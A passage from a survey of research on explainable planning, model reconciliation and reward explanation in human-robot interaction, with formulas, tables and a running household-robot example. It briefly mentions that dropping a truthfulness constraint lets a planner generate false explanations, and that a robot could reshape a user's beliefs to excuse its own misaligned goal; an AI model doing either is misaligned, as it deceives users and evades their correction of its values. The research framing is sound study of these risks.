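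On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 after an explanation. It worsened by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot. The explanation condition differed significantly from the other two, but the differences depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. After an explanation, the robot gave more weight to the feature it had named. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the reward worsened even after an explanation.

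Merker and colleagues defend the unequal treatment by pointing out that the robot can't assume people focused on a feature unless it asked them to. This is reasonable, and it suggests another benefit of explaining. Once Mara's robot has told her what it is unsure about, it can better judge what her next action is meant to show.

The participants who watched the robot were in a similar position to the commanders who saw only the scouts' best plans, and they often misidentified the feature the robot had trouble with. Still, five of the 12 preferred watching, five preferred the explanation and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked watching said it gave them a concrete movement to correct. The explanations also didn't significantly reduce workload.

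### When the user misreads the robot

In their work on belief-driven value alignment, Li and colleagues drop the assumption that the human knows the robot's belief. Their simulated human estimates it from the robot's actions using a particle filter. The human keeps 100 guesses about the robot's belief. After each action, the human gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely, and replaces unlikely guesses with copies of likelier ones.

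In a cooking task and a navigation task, this method brought the robot closer to the human's values than three earlier methods did. More rational humans (those with a higher β) came to interpret the robot correctly sooner. This took about 80 steps at β = 10, about 140 at β = 5 and about 260 at β = 1, and it never happened at β = 0.5. But the robot learned the human's values better at β = 5 than at β = 10. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people are worse at choosing actions that teach the robot.

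Real people may find this much harder than the simulated human did. Commanders in the scout game who saw only proposals did not get measurably better at understanding the robots over about 15 rounds, and few users would continue for 80 rounds.

The robot in this method also doesn't check whether the human has understood it. When it plans and learns, it uses its own belief in place of the human's estimate of that belief, on the grounds that the two will eventually match. Until they do, it interprets the human's actions as if the human understood it correctly, so it could repeat the mistake of Mara's robot, which took being switched off as evidence that she didn't want quiet sweeping.

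## Explanation as correction of the user's model of the system

Li and colleagues' robot acted as if the human already understood it, but other researchers assume that users have false beliefs about the system and use explanations to correct them. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticise earlier planning systems for explaining plans only in terms of the system's own model. They call this a soliloquy. Such an explanation may be enough for an engineer who knows how the system works, but Mara has a different model, so a plan that is sensible in the robot's model may make no sense in hers.

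### Why a good plan can look wrong

A planning model here consists of the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and the actions the robot can take. Each action has a cost as well as preconditions and effects. Call the robot's model M_R and the user's model of the robot M_H. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot picks a plan that is best in its own model:

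C(π, M_R) = C\*(M_R).

The user judges the same plan in M_H, where something cheaper may seem possible:

C(π, M_H) > C\*(M_H).

A plan that would fail in M_H counts as infinitely expensive there.

The robot could avoid the problem by following the plan the user expects, but that plan may be worse or may not work at all. In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its own plan and changes M_H. It looks for differences between the two models that, once the user accepts them, make its plan the best one in the user's model too. Every difference it states must be true in M_R. If a designer removes this restriction, the same process can produce false explanations, as in work cited by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*.

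### The Fetch robot

Fetch is a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that it can raise and lower. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A user who doesn't know this asks it to carry a block to another place and expects three actions: pick up the block, move, and put the block down. The robot takes four, because it tucks its arm before moving, which also lowers its torso.

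To the user, the tuck looks like a wasted step. The user's model lacks three facts:

- A: moving requires a tucked arm.
- B: moving requires a lowered torso.
- C: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the robot need only state A. The three-action plan then fails in the user's model, and no plan shorter than the robot's works. Checking all the combinations shows why the choice of fact matters.

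| What the robot tells the user | Shortest plan in the user's model | How the robot's plan looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 actions | One step too long |
| A | 4 actions | Best |
| B | 4 actions, with a crouch and no tuck | Impossible, because the torso is still up |
| C | 3 actions | One step too long |
| A and B | 5 actions, with a tuck and a crouch | Impossible, because the torso is still up |
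| A and C | 4 actions | Best |
| B and C | 4 actions | Best, tied with crouching |
| A, B and C | 4 actions | Best |

Stating only B makes matters worse, because the plan that looked wasteful to the user now looks impossible. B is true, but it helps the user make sense of the plan only if they also know C.

### How much the robot should say

Chakraborti and colleagues define several properties that an explanation should have. It is complete if the robot's plan is the best plan in the user's updated model, M̂:

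C(π, M̂) = C\*(M̂).

In the table, A is complete and B is not. An explanation is concise if it contains few differences, which makes it easier for the user to take in. It is monotonic if it stays complete whatever else the user later learns about the robot's model. A is not monotonic, because a user who has heard A and later learns B will expect a tuck and a separate crouch, and will think the robot has left something out. A and C together are monotonic, and so are B and C, the pair that Chakraborti and colleagues use as their example.

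A monotonic explanation can still leave the user with a false belief. Someone who has heard B and C may think the robot can move safely after crouching with its arm out. The definition only guarantees that learning the truth won't make this plan look wrong. If the user later steers the robot by hand, they could make it fall over because they don't know the missing fact.

These properties lead to four types of explanation. A model patch states every difference between the two models, so it is complete and monotonic but can be very long. A plan patch states only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. It is easy to compute, but it can include facts the user doesn't need and omit facts they do need. For instance, a plan patch would not correct a user who expects a better plan because of a false belief about an action the robot never takes. A minimally complete explanation is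 the shortest complete one, which for Fetch is A. A minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest monotonic one, which for Fetch contains two facts.

In Miller's terms, a complete explanation answers a contrastive question with a very broad foil, "Why this plan and not any other?" Sreedharan and colleagues note that a user who names a particular alternative may need less, because the robot then only has to show that its plan is at least as good as that one. If Mara asks why it didn't start in the kitchen, it can compare the two routes without explaining why it didn't start in the bathroom, though she may ask about that next.

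### Searching through possible models

To find these explanations, a program first breaks each model into small statements, such as "moving has the precondition that the arm is tucked". If the two models differ in n statements, the user could end up with any of 2ⁿ models, depending on which differences the robot states. The three differences in the Fetch example give the eight rows of the table, and ten differences would give 1,024 possible models.

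The search for a minimally complete explanation starts from the user's model and changes one statement at a time to match the robot's model. It tries smaller sets of changes before larger ones and stops at the first model in which the robot's plan is best. To save time, it begins with changes to actions that appear in either the robot's plan or the plan the user expects. It must still solve a whole planning problem to check each model.

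The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts instead from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of facts that the robot can safely leave unsaid. The remaining facts form the explanation. If leaving out certain facts makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip every larger set that contains them. In four test problems with ten differences each, this shortcut reduced the number of models to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

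Chakraborti and colleagues tried the method on three standard planning domains, where they created the user's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model.

| Domain | Differences between the models | Minimally complete explanation | Minimally monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | 10 | 2 or 3 | 3 to 5 |
| Rover (planetary exploration) | 10 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
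| Logistics (deliveries) | 5 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |

In the first two domains, the robot could leave out most of the differences. In Logistics, almost every difference affected the plan, so the user needed to hear nearly all of them, and there was little benefit in searching for a shorter explanation.

The search also slows down quickly as the number of differences grows. In BlocksWorld it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the check for the best plan with simpler tests, such as whether the plan works and whether each action contributes to a later one. This version gave incomplete explanations on two Logistics problems, returning three differences when the shortest complete explanation had five.

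Several explanations can also tie for the shortest. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues cite a study by Zahedi and colleagues in which users valued some explanations more than others that were equivalent in theory. The number of facts in an explanation therefore only roughly measures how good it is for a person.

### Tests with people

Sreedharan and colleagues describe two experiments in which Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation in 2019. In one, participants had a floor plan of a building and watched a simulated robot navigate it. They judged whether the robot's plan was possible and whether it was the best one, with rewards that discouraged wrong answers. They could ask for explanations, which revealed details missing from their floor plan. Most participants judged the plans correctly, and most found the explanations useful and easy to understand.

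In the other experiment, participants explained why a given plan was the best after seeing both the robot's map and the map of the person they were explaining to. Most of their explanations matched types from the 2017 paper. When the experimenters asked them to give as little information as possible, most participants produced minimally complete explanations.

This second result is good evidence that the formal definition describes something people do naturally. The first shows that people can use such explanations in favourable conditions. The experimenters had supplied the participants' map, so the program could identify exactly what was missing from it. People can also compare routes on a floor plan fairly easily by eye. Model reconciliation in its original form assumes that the system always has an accurate copy of the user's model and that the user can always plan as well as the system.

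### When the system is unsure what the user believes

Sreedharan and colleagues relax the first assumption by letting the user's model contain uncertain entries. Each one is a precondition, effect or fact that the user may or may not believe in, with a probability attached. With k uncertain entries, the user has one of 2ᵏ possible models. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it works:

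R(E) = Σ P(Mᵢ), over every Mᵢ in which the plan is best once the user has heard E.

Suppose Fetch estimates a 30% chance that its user already knows B, that moving requires a lowered torso. Stating A works if the user doesn't know B, so its robustness is 0.7. If the user does know B, stating A makes the robot's plan look impossible, and they need to be told C. Stating C alone has a robustness of 0.3. Stating A and C together works in both cases, so its robustness is 1. Sreedharan and colleagues call such an explanation conformant.

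The robot can find such an explanation by checking just two models instead of every possible one. In the most permissive model, every uncertain effect that helps is real and no uncertain precondition applies. In the least permissive, every uncertain precondition applies and none of those effects are real. If the robot's plan works in the least permissive model, it works in all of them. If no other plan beats it in the most permissive model, where other plans do best, none beats it in any other.

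A conformant explanation often includes things the user already knows, which Sreedharan and colleagues warn can annoy people and reduce their trust. The robot can instead ask first what the user knows. If Fetch asks whether the user knows that it has to lower its torso, it then needs to explain only one more fact, C if the user says yes or A if the user says no. Sometimes the answer makes an explanation unnecessary. In a search-and-rescue example from the book, the robot asks its commander, "Are you aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed?" She says yes, so the robot knows that its plan already looks best to her.

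Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, replace the yes-or-no entries with degrees of belief. Each statement in the user's model has a weight, and the probability of a possible state of affairs is

P(ω) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢ, over the statements that are true in ω),

where ω is the state of affairs, wᵢ the weight of statement i, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. As with a two-unit advantage in the Boltzmann rule, a single statement of weight 2 gets a probability of 0.88. An explanation no longer has to make the conclusion certain. It should raise the conclusion's probability in the user's model while conflicting as little as possible with what the user probably believes. Vasileiou and colleagues evaluated their algorithms on benchmark problems. This tests whether a computer can find such explanations,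 but not where the weights for a real person would come from.

### When the system starts with no user model

In *On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022), the robot learns the user's model through conversation. In each round the robot proposes its plan with an explanation, which is empty at first. The user can accept, say which parts of the explanation they already knew, say which step of the plan would fail and why, or offer a better plan.

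In one example, block a sits on block b, and the goal is to have b on a. The robot's plan takes four actions: lift a off b, put a down, pick up b, and stack b on a. The user replies that one action, stacking b on a, would be enough. The robot can now tell which belief led to that answer, and it explains that it must be holding b before it can stack it. The user then suggests picking up b and stacking it on a. The robot explains that it can't pick up b while something is on top of it. The user then agrees with the robot's plan.

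The user still has a false belief about how lifting one block off another works, but the robot never detects it because the belief doesn't affect this plan. In another problem, it would lead the user to suggest a plan that can't work according to the robot's model. Each alternative a user proposes is therefore evidence about the user's model, and more direct evidence than the movements that inverse planning uses.

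Dung and Son tested the method on 12 problems, changing the user's model in six ways. The two sides reached agreement in one to seven rounds, even where the explanation had to contain 41 changes. A complete dialogue took between 2 seconds and 69 minutes, and most of that time went to repeated planning by both sides. However, a second program played the human user. It answered truthfully, stored every correction and could identify the exact precondition that failed at a given step, whereas a person like Mara would be more likely to object without identifying the fault.

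Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) also learn from what the user says, and estimate the user's model from the arguments exchanged in a dialogue.

Another approach uses no explicit user model. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a program that learns from earlier users' reactions to predict whether someone who has heard certain facts will find a step of the plan understandable. The robot then looks for the set of facts that is easiest to convey and makes every step understandable. This works only if the new user thinks much like the earlier ones. The goal also changes from making the plan the best one in the user's model, as in the original method, to resolving the user's puzzlement.

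### When the user cannot work out the best plan

The second assumption fails even when the user has all the information the robot has. Suppose Mara's robot has eight rooms to clean, and she knows all the distances between them. There are 40,320 possible orders, so she can't tell whether the robot's order is the shortest. Her model already matches the robot's, so model reconciliation has no difference to correct. Some of the Lunar Lander players may have had the same difficulty.

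Sreedharan and colleagues list several ways to help. Mara can propose an order, and the robot can compare the length of her route with the length of its own. If she asks why it didn't begin in the bedroom, it can show her one route that does and point out that it is longer. This is easy to follow, but it doesn't prove that every route starting in the bedroom is longer. The robot can also simplify the problem, for example by treating neighbouring rooms as one, or explain how it reaches an intermediate goal instead of explaining the whole plan.

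A simplified model can help with both assumptions. If the robot doesn't know what the user believes, it can assume that the user has the robot's model with some details missing, or even an empty model in which any plan seems possible. When the user proposes an alternative plan, the robot looks for the simplest version of its model that shows why the alternative fails, so that the user has less to learn and work out.

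These methods come from techniques for reducing computation, and nobody knows how closely the amount of computation matches human effort. Sreedharan and colleagues write that a systematic solution would need an accurate model of how people reason, which they consider a long way off.

### When the system's model is wrong

Vasileiou and colleagues point out that model reconciliation also assumes the system's own model is correct, so only the user's model changes. This assumption is reasonable for facts about the robot's body, since Fetch's engineers know better than its user whether it will fall over. It is less reasonable for facts about Mara's home, where she may know that the hall floor is wet.

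The assumption is usually wrong for goals. The statements that make up a model include its goal, and the method treats a difference in goals like any other difference. Suppose Mara thinks the robot is trying to clean the flat quietly, while its goal is only to clean the flat. A complete explanation could be "Quiet is not part of my goal." Vacuuming during the nap would then make sense in her updated model. But the robot is supposed to serve Mara's values, so the robot's goal should change instead of her model. The explanation is still useful if she objects to it. Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) write that the person can either accept the update or negotiate, for instance to change the robot's model.

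Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, build a framework around such negotiation. Neither side starts with a complete picture of the task, the surroundings or the other's preferences. Each has a plan and a prediction of what the other will do, and the aim is to find explanations in both directions that minimise

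d(human's prediction of robot, robot's plan) + d(robot's prediction of human, human's plan),

where d measures how far a prediction is from the actual plan.

A conversation starts when the person interrupts or when the robot sees them do something it didn't expect. In the second case, the robot says what it expected and what it saw, and asks about the difference. A language model then decides from the reply whether the robot or the person is missing a fact. If the robot is missing it, the robot changes its model and says how. If the person is missing it, the robot tells them the fact and asks them to repeat it. Having the person repeat the fact is a simple check that the explanation worked, and the robots in the scout game had no such check.

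Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, but they report no results. Both would have correct but incomplete information, so combining what they know would always give the right answer. The experiment would not test what happens when the person and the robot contradict each other and at least one must be wrong.

### Two remedies for one mismatch

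The quiet-cleaning example is a failure of both explanation and value alignment. Sreedharan and Kambhampati treat the two problems together in *Revisiting Value Alignment Through the Lens of Human-Aware AI*. They argue that most current solutions to value alignment sideline the human or make unrealistic assumptions about how people interact with AI systems, and they propose a formal account that extends the models behind explainable AI. They use "human-aware AI" to mean systems that account for people's mental models when planning, including what people believe about the system.

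In this account, a user picks a goal by predicting what the robot would do if given it. The prediction can be wrong because the user has a false model of the robot or reasons incorrectly, so the robot's behaviour can surprise the user even when it does exactly what they asked.

The robot can remove the mismatch by explaining itself, which changes what the user expects, or by working out what the user expected and changing what it aims for. *Goal Alignment*, which Sreedharan co-wrote, takes the second approach and describes it as inverting the process of explanation. Both approaches start from the same second-order estimate. The robot uses the difference between the models to decide what to tell the user in the first approach, and to reinterpret what the user has told it in the second.

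Choosing the wrong remedy can leave the user worse off. If Mara expects the robot to carry the block in three actions, an explanation is the right remedy, because the three-action plan might tip the block over. But if she expects the robot to be quiet, explaining the noise without reducing it would still leave the baby awake.

### When a stated goal misleads

*Goal Alignment* illustrates the second remedy with a user who asks a robot for tea. The easiest plan is to use the nearest leaves, which are poor ones left at the bottom of a cupboard. The user wanted good leaves but didn't say so, perhaps because they never thought the robot might use the others.

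The user also describes how to do it: fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can't follow the plan, but the plan is still good evidence of what the user wants if the robot works out what would have happened in the user's model, where it can climb.

Formally, G_H is the goal the user stated and G\* is the complete goal they have in mind. The stated goal is misaligned if the robot has some plan that achieves G_H but not G\*. The robot runs the user's plan in the user's model to get S, the set of facts the user expects to be true at the end. The user thinks the plan achieves everything they want, so

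G_H ⊆ G\* ⊆ S.

Here S includes the tea, the good leaves and the use of the ladder. If the robot could make everything in S true, it would certainly satisfy the user without asking anything. It can't use the ladder, so it has to find out which facts in S matter.

Asking "Is tea really all you want?" wouldn't help, because people don't think to mention what they take for granted. The paper's example is that nobody would specify that tea should contain water. The robot instead asks about individual facts, such as whether the user cares about the ladder. It decides which facts to ask about partly from how well each one explains the user's plan:

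P(f is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β |C(user's plan) − C(cheapest plan for G_H and f)|).

Both costs come from the user's model, and β has the same role as in the Boltzmann rule. The user's plan for tea has five actions. Suppose that taking the nearest leaves and making tea would need only two. If the user just wanted tea in a cup, the other three actions would be pointless, so with β = 1 this reading gets a weight of e⁻³, or about 0.05. If they wanted good leaves, all five actions would be necessary, so that reading gets a weight of 1. The reading that they wanted to use the ladder also gets a high weight, since a plan that has to use it would be just as long. When the user says they don't care about the ladder, the robot can look for another way to get the good leaves.

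The robot stops asking once it has a plan that achieves everything the user has said yes to and everything the robot hasn't asked about. It also stops if the user says yes to something impossible. It then reports that no plan exists, and could explain why. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies model reconciliation to this kind of explanation for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous change.

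In the tea example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average and never more than eight. The researchers also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, in which they deleted one part of the goal and altered the user's model at random.

| Domain | Problems solved without a question | Average questions in the other problems | Facts the robot could have asked about in those problems |
|---|---|---|---|
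| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 2.6 to 7.3 | 3 to 8 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1 | 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14 | 24 and 25 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 9.8 to 10.8 | 12 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 | 55 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could achieve everything the user expected and didn't need to ask questions. In the others, it often asked about more than half of the possible facts. Few people would answer 29 questions for one task, even if that is fewer than the possible 55. An explanation might work better in such cases. If the robot said that it can't climb ladders, the user could mention the good leaves without having to answer a long series of questions.

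The method assumes that the robot knows the user's model, as the original form of model reconciliation does. Its simulated users also answered every question correctly, while real people may not know whether they care about something until it goes wrong. Because the method treats each fact as either part of the goal or not, Mara can specify that the baby must stay asleep, but not that quiet matters to her three and a half times as much as speed.

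## Showing a user which values the system has learned

A reward function can use weights to record how much more Mara values quiet than speed. But if the robot has learned the weights from her behaviour, some of them will probably be wrong, and she can correct them only if she knows what they are.

Watching a robot may not show a user which values it has learned. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which drivers stop for people walking dogs. The recordings fit a reward for stopping for people, but they also fit a reward for stopping only when a person and a dog appear together, for a person or a dog, or for any object, including a leaf. Some of these rewards lead to different behavior only when a dog crosses alone, which never happens in the recordings. More recordings of the same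 kind don't resolve the ambiguity. In the paper's tests, a learned linear reward stopped improving after 128 recorded trips.

### Transparent value alignment

*Transparent Value Alignment* is the title of both a conference paper by Sanneman and Shah (2023) and a longer doctoral thesis by Sanneman (2023). In this approach, the robot infers a person's values from what the person does, and the person uses the robot's explanations to infer what it has learned. The scouts that displayed their changing weights are an example.

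*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, an earlier paper by Sanneman and Shah, divides reward explanations into two categories. A feature-space explanation describes the reward itself, for example "I put 70% on speed, 20% on quiet and 10% on electricity." A policy-space explanation describes the behaviour that results from the reward, for example by showing Mara which rooms the robot would vacuum during the nap.

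To test whether an explanation has worked, Sanneman proposes four measures of how well a person's reward function matches a robot's. A factor analysis of data from a human experiment found two components underlying these measures. Feature alignment is agreement about the goals and their weights, and policy alignment is agreement about the behaviour they lead to. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) gives a formula for one measure of each kind.

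For feature alignment, the user ranks the goals as they think the robot does. Each ranking consists of comparisons between pairs of goals, and the score is

feature ranking = comparisons in both rankings ÷ comparisons in either ranking.

Suppose Mara thinks the robot ranks quiet first, speed second and electricity third, but it ranks speed first and quiet second. The two rankings share two of their four distinct pairwise comparisons, so she scores 0.5.

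For policy alignment, the user demonstrates the plan they think the robot would consider best:

best demonstration = 1 − (R(best plan) − R(user's plan)) ÷ (R(best plan) − R(worst plan)).

R is the reward under the values the robot has learned. If R is 10 for the best cleaning route, 0 for the worst and 6 for Mara's, she scores 0.6. She could rank the goals perfectly and still score low because she can't work out the best route through eight rooms.

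Sanneman and Shah then compared a broad range of explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When reward functions had more features, participants had a higher workload and understood less. Stating the reward directly was effective however many features it had, but giving all or nearly all of it also increased workload. The next best method was abstraction, which groups related features. In complex settings it reduced workload, and participants rated it more favourably. Sanneman's thesis adds that the abstraction has to suit the domain, the situation and the user. If the robot told Mara that it puts 80% on "getting the job done cheaply and quickly", she would have less to remember but wouldn't know how much of that was electricity.

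### How much detail to give

Sanneman and colleagues looked for a way to generate such groupings automatically. Their method, the information bottleneck, chooses an abstraction Z that maximises

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z),

where X stands for the features and Y for the reward. The first term is how much Z reveals about the reward, and the second is how much detail about the features it retains. Here β sets the price of detail, so a higher β gives a coarser explanation.

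In one experiment, 51 people saw simplified maps of a 25-square grid in which each square had its own reward. Each map divided the grid into one to eight regions. Participants then ranked features of the grid and drew the most rewarding path. The researchers analysed 45 people's answers and measured each map's distortion, the average squared error in predicting the rewards from it.

| | Grid with random rewards | Grid with rewards that fall off from one square |
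|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

The correlations with feature ranking are less impressive than they look. A map that gives two squares the same colour can't show which is worth more, and the researchers deliberately included maps drawn without regard to the rewards, such as vertical strips. In a second experiment, where the reward depended on colours, distortion did not correlate significantly with people's choice of path.

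The researchers say their method can tailor explanations to a user, because a designer could give a busy person a less detailed version. That would fit an explanation to how much Mara can take in, but not to what she already believes about the robot.

### Two users who need different examples

Even when a robot can state its weights, people may struggle to predict its behaviour from them. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) argue that prediction is especially hard when there are many features, or when a feature is difficult to define, such as how aggressively a car drives. They cite a study by Sukkerd and colleagues suggesting that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany the weights.

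A robot can choose which demonstrations to show a user by modelling the user as an inverse reinforcement learner. It predicts what reward weights the user would infer from each example of its behaviour, and shows the examples that bring the user's estimate closest to the true weights.

For example, suppose Mara and her neighbour Jonas share a robot that carries parcels across a muddy yard. The robot's reward, taken from a delivery robot in the paper by Lee and colleagues, is −1 for each step and −3 for crossing a patch of mud. Mara and Jonas both know the penalty for a step, but each thinks the penalty for mud might be 1, 3 or 5. Mara suspects it is low, while Jonas suspects it is high enough that the robot would go a long way to avoid mud.

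The robot can show the user one of two trips. On the first, avoiding the mud takes two extra steps, so the robot goes around it. This rules out a mud penalty of 1, because with that penalty the robot would have driven through. On the second, avoiding the mud takes four extra steps and the robot drives through, which rules out a penalty of 5.

| Cost of mud | Mara at first | Mara after the detour | Mara after the crossing | Jonas at first | Jonas after the detour | Jonas after the crossing |
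|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 (correct) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0 |

Each user learns much more from the trip that contradicts what they expected, which is the detour for Mara and the crossing for Jonas.

Showing a user the wrong trip can even lower her confidence in the correct cost. Suppose Mara thinks the robot sometimes makes mistakes, choosing according to the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Seeing the detour then raises her probability for the correct cost from 0.30 to 0.46, but seeing the crossing lowers it to 0.27, because the crossing mostly supports her suspicion that the robot assigns little or no cost to mud.

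With only two trips to choose from, the robot could show both to every user and would not need a user model. A model becomes more useful when the reward has many features and users would not watch an example for every possible misunderstanding.

### How people learn from examples

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested this kind of teaching with a simulated self-driving car. The car's reward had five features, including the distance to another car and changes in speed. The program used Bayes' rule to predict which feature weights, θ, the user would infer from a series of examples. It then searched 21,216 traffic situations for those in which the car's behaviour would most increase the probability of the true θ.

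It is hard to know how probable a person would find an example under each θ. A perfect learner would discard any θ for which the car's path was not exactly the best. It would need only one example in this task, because every other θ would have produced a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also tried models in which the user keeps a θ if its best path is close enough to the one shown, or considers it less likely the further apart the two paths are. They measured closeness by reward, by position on the road or by strategy, such as merging in front of a car or behind it.

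Of 191 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 161 passed an attention check and were kept in the study. After watching the examples, participants saw six new situations and picked which of four paths the car would take. The best model assumed that people discard a θ only when its path looks clearly different on the road. It led to significantly better scores than the model of a perfect learner (p = .025), although choosing the best of five models before comparing it with one other makes such a result more likely by chance. Showing more examples did not by itself help (r = 0.03).

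The best model did not significantly beat a random selection of situations (p = .23). Huang and colleagues explained this by looking at participants' mistakes. Participants who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. They did worse on the strategy they had not seen than people who had seen no merging at all. When the researchers made sure the examples covered every strategy, the best model did beat the random selection (p = .049), while random examples with the same coverage did not (p = .159). This is some evidence for using a user model, but it is weak, because the result would not stay significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

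### Surprising the user

Huang and colleagues started every user with the same beliefs. Lee and colleagues also began with a general assumption, that people expect a robot to avoid unnecessary steps, but they used the user model to work out what people would expect to see next. After each example, the program draws several possible sets of weights from its estimate of the user's belief. For each set, it works out the path that a user with those weights would expect, and compares it with the robot's actual path. The comparison narrows down the weights w:

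w · (features of the robot's path − features of the expected path) ≥ 0.

In the yard, a user who expects the robot to take a four-step detour sees it cross one patch of mud instead. If the penalty for crossing mud is m steps, the formula gives −m + 4 ≥ 0, so the penalty can be at most four steps. The program picks the example that would rule out the most weights.

Lee and colleagues tested 216 people and excluded four for very poor results. Participants watched examples in three simple games and then predicted the robot's best path in new situations. In the baseline groups, the program compared each path only with alternatives that began with a single different action. In two of the four groups, it introduced the features gradually.

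| How the program chose examples | Correct on easy tests | Correct on hard tests | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Baseline, features introduced gradually | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| From the user's expectations | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| From the user's expectations, features introduced gradually | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Across both ways of introducing features, examples based on expectations raised scores on hard tests from 0.37 to 0.44 (p = .048) but lowered them on easy tests from 0.90 to 0.83 (p = .002). The overall difference was not significant, and participants reported more mental effort. The loss on easy tests came entirely from the group that was shown all the features at once. Apparently an example can be too surprising to help, especially if it changes several beliefs together.

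Everyone in a group saw the same examples, so the program fitted them to a typical user. If Mara had missed the point of the detour, it would have continued as if she had understood. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests between the examples. The new program used a particle filter to update its estimate of the user's beliefs from their answers, and chose further examples in real time. In a user study, this reduced the regret of people's test answers (the reward they lost compared with the best answer) by 43% relative to a baseline.

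That is better evidence for tailoring than the 2022 result, because the examples depended on each person's answers. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) proposes adding demonstrations of deliberately poor behaviour and asking users to explain what they believe about the robot. Mara's explanation could reveal a misunderstanding that her test answers did not show.

A robot that is still learning a user's preferences can also reveal its current estimate of them through the questions it asks. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) found that questions chosen only to inform the robot were no better than random ones at showing people what it had learned, and that questions chosen only to reveal its learning were no better than random ones at informing it about people's preferences. A method that considered both aims achieved both, so a robot doesn't have to give up useful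 questions to avoid misleading the user, as the designers of the scout game feared it would.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot explains in words which feature it is unsure about before asking for a preference. The user study varies this explanation separately from how the robot chooses its questions, which the study by Merker and colleagues did not do.

### When the reward is not a weighted sum

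The examples so far add up features with fixed weights. Mathematically, this is a mild restriction, because a feature can be as complicated as the designer likes, including the output of a neural network. Explanation is much more restrictive, because the user has to understand the features. Mara can make sense of a weight on quiet, but not one on the forty-sixth unit of a network.

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain a learned reward function by showing the user only behaviour and rewards. They pair something the system did with an alternative from the same starting point, and give the average reward for each. In their illustration, a car drives straight and gets +4, while swerving towards the next lane would have earned +2. From this, the user can guess that the reward function penalises swerving.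 The method works for any reward function that can score a course of action, including a neural network.

The program looks for pairs that differ clearly in reward but are otherwise similar. It also prefers alternatives that are realistic, short and different from earlier ones, and that start at an important moment. Wehner and colleagues propose calibrating the program to each user by trying different weightings of these six criteria and keeping the one that teaches that user most. This would tailor the explanations without estimating what the user believes.

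So far, the only learner has been another neural network. It was trained on 800 pairs from a game about rescuing people from a burning building, then predicted the rewards of new pairs. Its predictions correlated with the true rewards at 0.60 at most, so it learned them only partly. Brevity hardly helped the network, but Wehner and colleagues caution that it might still help people, who can consider only a few features at once.

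Mahmud and colleagues let the user correct the system's reward function by responding to explanations of it. The system states the reward it assigns to a situation and how much each feature contributed. For the car, the explanation might show that the dog barely affected the reward. If the user disapproves, the system explains a different reward function that also fits the recordings, and the user picks the explanation closer to what they meant. The system then updates its reward function and repeats the process.

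For a linear reward, these contributions can be the weights themselves, so a user who could supply one fully correct explanation would settle the matter at once. Choosing between two explanations is easier and reveals less. If the pairs are random and the user always answers correctly, the number of choices that removes x% of the candidate reward functions is, on average,

k = log₂(1 ÷ (1 − x/100)).

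Seven choices would remove 99%. The type of explanation also matters. A saliency map shows how strongly a feature counts but not in which direction, so the car could learn that dogs matter without learning whether to stop for them.

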